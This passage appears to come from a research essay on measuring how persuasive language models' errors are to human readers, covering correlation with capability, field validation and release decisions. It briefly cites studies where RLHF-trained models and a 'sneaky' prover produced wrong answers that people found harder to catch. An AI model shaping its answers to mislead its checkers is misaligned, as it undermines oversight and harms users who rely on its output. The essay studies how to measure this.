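Scores on Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat had a correlation of 0.56. Their correlations with capability were 0.90 and 0.63, and the product of those, 0.57, is the correlation we would expect if capability were their only link. Controlling for capability reduced the correlation to −0.01, so capability explains all of their agreement. For False Claim and Reduce Meat, the same control raised the correlation from −0.11 to 0.39, because more capable models do better on Reduce Meat but decline False Claim more often. Across all pairs of reliable tests, the average correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

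### Does a correlation with capability make a property unimportant?

A score that correlates with capability can still describe a serious problem. Ren and colleagues found that knowledge useful for biological weapons rose steeply with capability (the safety score's correlation with capability was −0.88), and they treat this as a reason to work on the problem. In *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in long conversations, the more capable models also mostly had higher manipulation scores, although GPT-5.4 was an exception. If errors became more convincing as models improved, developers would have more reason to measure how convincing those errors are.

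*Safetywashing* mainly makes an argument about where to spend research effort. If a problem shrinks as models become more capable, researchers may do more good by working on one that doesn't. The argument applies to benchmarks that developers try to improve on. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, explicitly excludes diagnostic benchmarks, which measure whether a model has reached some threshold. It also warns that a high correlation with capability may mean only that the benchmark fails to capture the property it is meant to measure, and that correlations can change as models improve. For example, TruthfulQA's correlation with capability was lower among weaker models.

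Correlations also depend on which models researchers include. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, reported a rank correlation of −0.64 between two of the scores across seven models, which suggested a trade-off. Across eighteen models, the correlation was 0.02. Researchers who use only a handful of models to test whether error persuasiveness is distinct from capability could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

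Even a correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, and a hospital choosing between two equally capable models would want to know about that third.

### Prediction outside the laboratory

Laboratory scores can be very poor predictors of what people do. In the Oxford study of medical advice, models' exam scores did not predict how well their users did. A test of error persuasiveness should predict behavior better because it includes human readers, but researchers would have to show that it does.

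Suppose an architecture firm randomly gives half of its offices model A and the other half model B. In the laboratory, readers accepted 60% of A's errors and 40% of B's. Over six months, a reviewer checks a random sample of each model's answers and records which errors ended up in the drawings. The sample contains 50 errors from A, of which 25 (50%) ended up in the drawings, and 80 from B, of which 28 (35%) did. The laboratory test therefore ranked the models correctly, although it overestimated both rates. Comparing only the totals, 25 and 28, would have suggested that A's errors were easier to catch.

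The reviewer has to draw the sample at random. If the firm counted only the errors that staff reported, it would miss the most convincing ones, because nobody noticed them. The laboratory score should also predict the results better than accuracy alone, because otherwise the firm has no reason to pay for it.

### Changing the errors on purpose

If researchers make a model's errors easier to spot, its score should fall. Experiments with people have tested several such changes, most of which altered the readers' situation. For example, feedback made students less likely to abandon a correct answer for one from a chatbot that was always wrong, and people who received both payment and feedback followed faulty advice less often. These results show that the measure responds to the readers' situation, but a model's score should also respond to changes in the model.

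Two training experiments come closer to showing that the score measures something real. After Wen and colleagues trained a model with RLHF, readers accepted more wrong answers from it, but the interpretation of this result is disputed because information was missing from the training. In Kirchner and colleagues' maths experiment, people found the "sneaky" prover's solutions harder to judge as training went on, but only ten people took part.

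A more direct test would edit the answers. Researchers could take the response with the invented building amendment, remove the amendment and its fake quotation, and leave the wrong width. They would show the original to one group of readers and the edited version to another. They could also test a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different font. The score should fall after the first change and stay the same after the second. Mislead Debate would have failed the second check, since a limit on message length changed its ranking.

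### Which tests have researchers run?

This table applies the five tests to error persuasiveness and to the two related axes, signalling and whether errors occur where people expect them. A dash means none of the main experiments on that axis included the test.

| Test | Error persuasiveness | Signalling | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Partly: evaluators' verdicts on programs correlated at 0.63 | Partly: new readers of rewritten explanations gave similar results | Partly: people's reactions to new pairs of questions were predictable |
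| Agreement with other measures | Only with LLM judges, which matched people weakly | Partly: a phrase detector agreed with a reviewer on 80 of 97 examples | – |
| Separation from accuracy | One pair of equally accurate models: readers accepted 47% and 70% of errors | Admission of failure varied far more between training runs than accuracy | Eight models, with differences too small to interpret |
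| Prediction outside the laboratory | – | – | – |
| Response to an intervention | Yes for changes to readers' situation, less clearly for changes to the model | Yes: wording matched to the model's confidence helped readers | Partly: workers did worse after an update moved the errors |

Most of the entries come from studies with one to three models, and a correlation across models needs many more. Money is probably not the main obstacle. A study with 350 wrong answers from each of fifteen models would need 5,250 verdicts, or about 260 hours of reading at three minutes each. At the rates Wen and colleagues paid in their reading task, that would cost about $8,000 to $16,000, excluding the cost of finding the errors and establishing the ground truth. Testing a second method on the same models would roughly double the cost.

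### What can a release decision rest on?

Regulators and developers already pay attention to persuasion. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers of the most advanced models commit to evaluating systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers manipulation. MakeMePay and MakeMeSay are OpenAI's own tests, from its 2024 system card for o1 (a system card is a safety report published with a model).

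Tests like these measure whether a model can persuade or manipulate when told to, not how often people accept the mistakes it makes while trying to help. A developer could run both of OpenAI's games on a new model, get low scores, and still not know whether users will notice when it gets a drug dose wrong.

The nine-test comparison also gives regulators reason to distrust a single low score. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend asking which tasks the developer used, what it instructed the model to do and how it scored refusals. A developer can measure ability more directly by testing a model before its final safety training. They also recommend reporting how strongly each score correlates with capability. BBQ illustrates the risk of leaving this out. Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy score is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, although it seems to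 measure reasoning at least as much as bias.

Comparing two versions of a model on error persuasiveness is easier to defend than setting a fixed limit. Nobody has shown that a false positive rate of 50% is safe and 60% is not, and the same model's rate varies greatly with the readers and the conditions. A developer can test both versions on the model's intended task, showing their errors to the same kind of readers with the same time limit and tools. If the new version's errors are much more convincing, the developer could delay the release, add links to sources or restrict the model to uses where people check the answers.

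A small difference between two versions' scores could be due to chance. With 200 wrong answers from each version, each judged once by a different reader, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points either way. If a developer's false positive rate fell from 45% to 40%, that would not be enough evidence to claim that its new model's errors are easier to catch.
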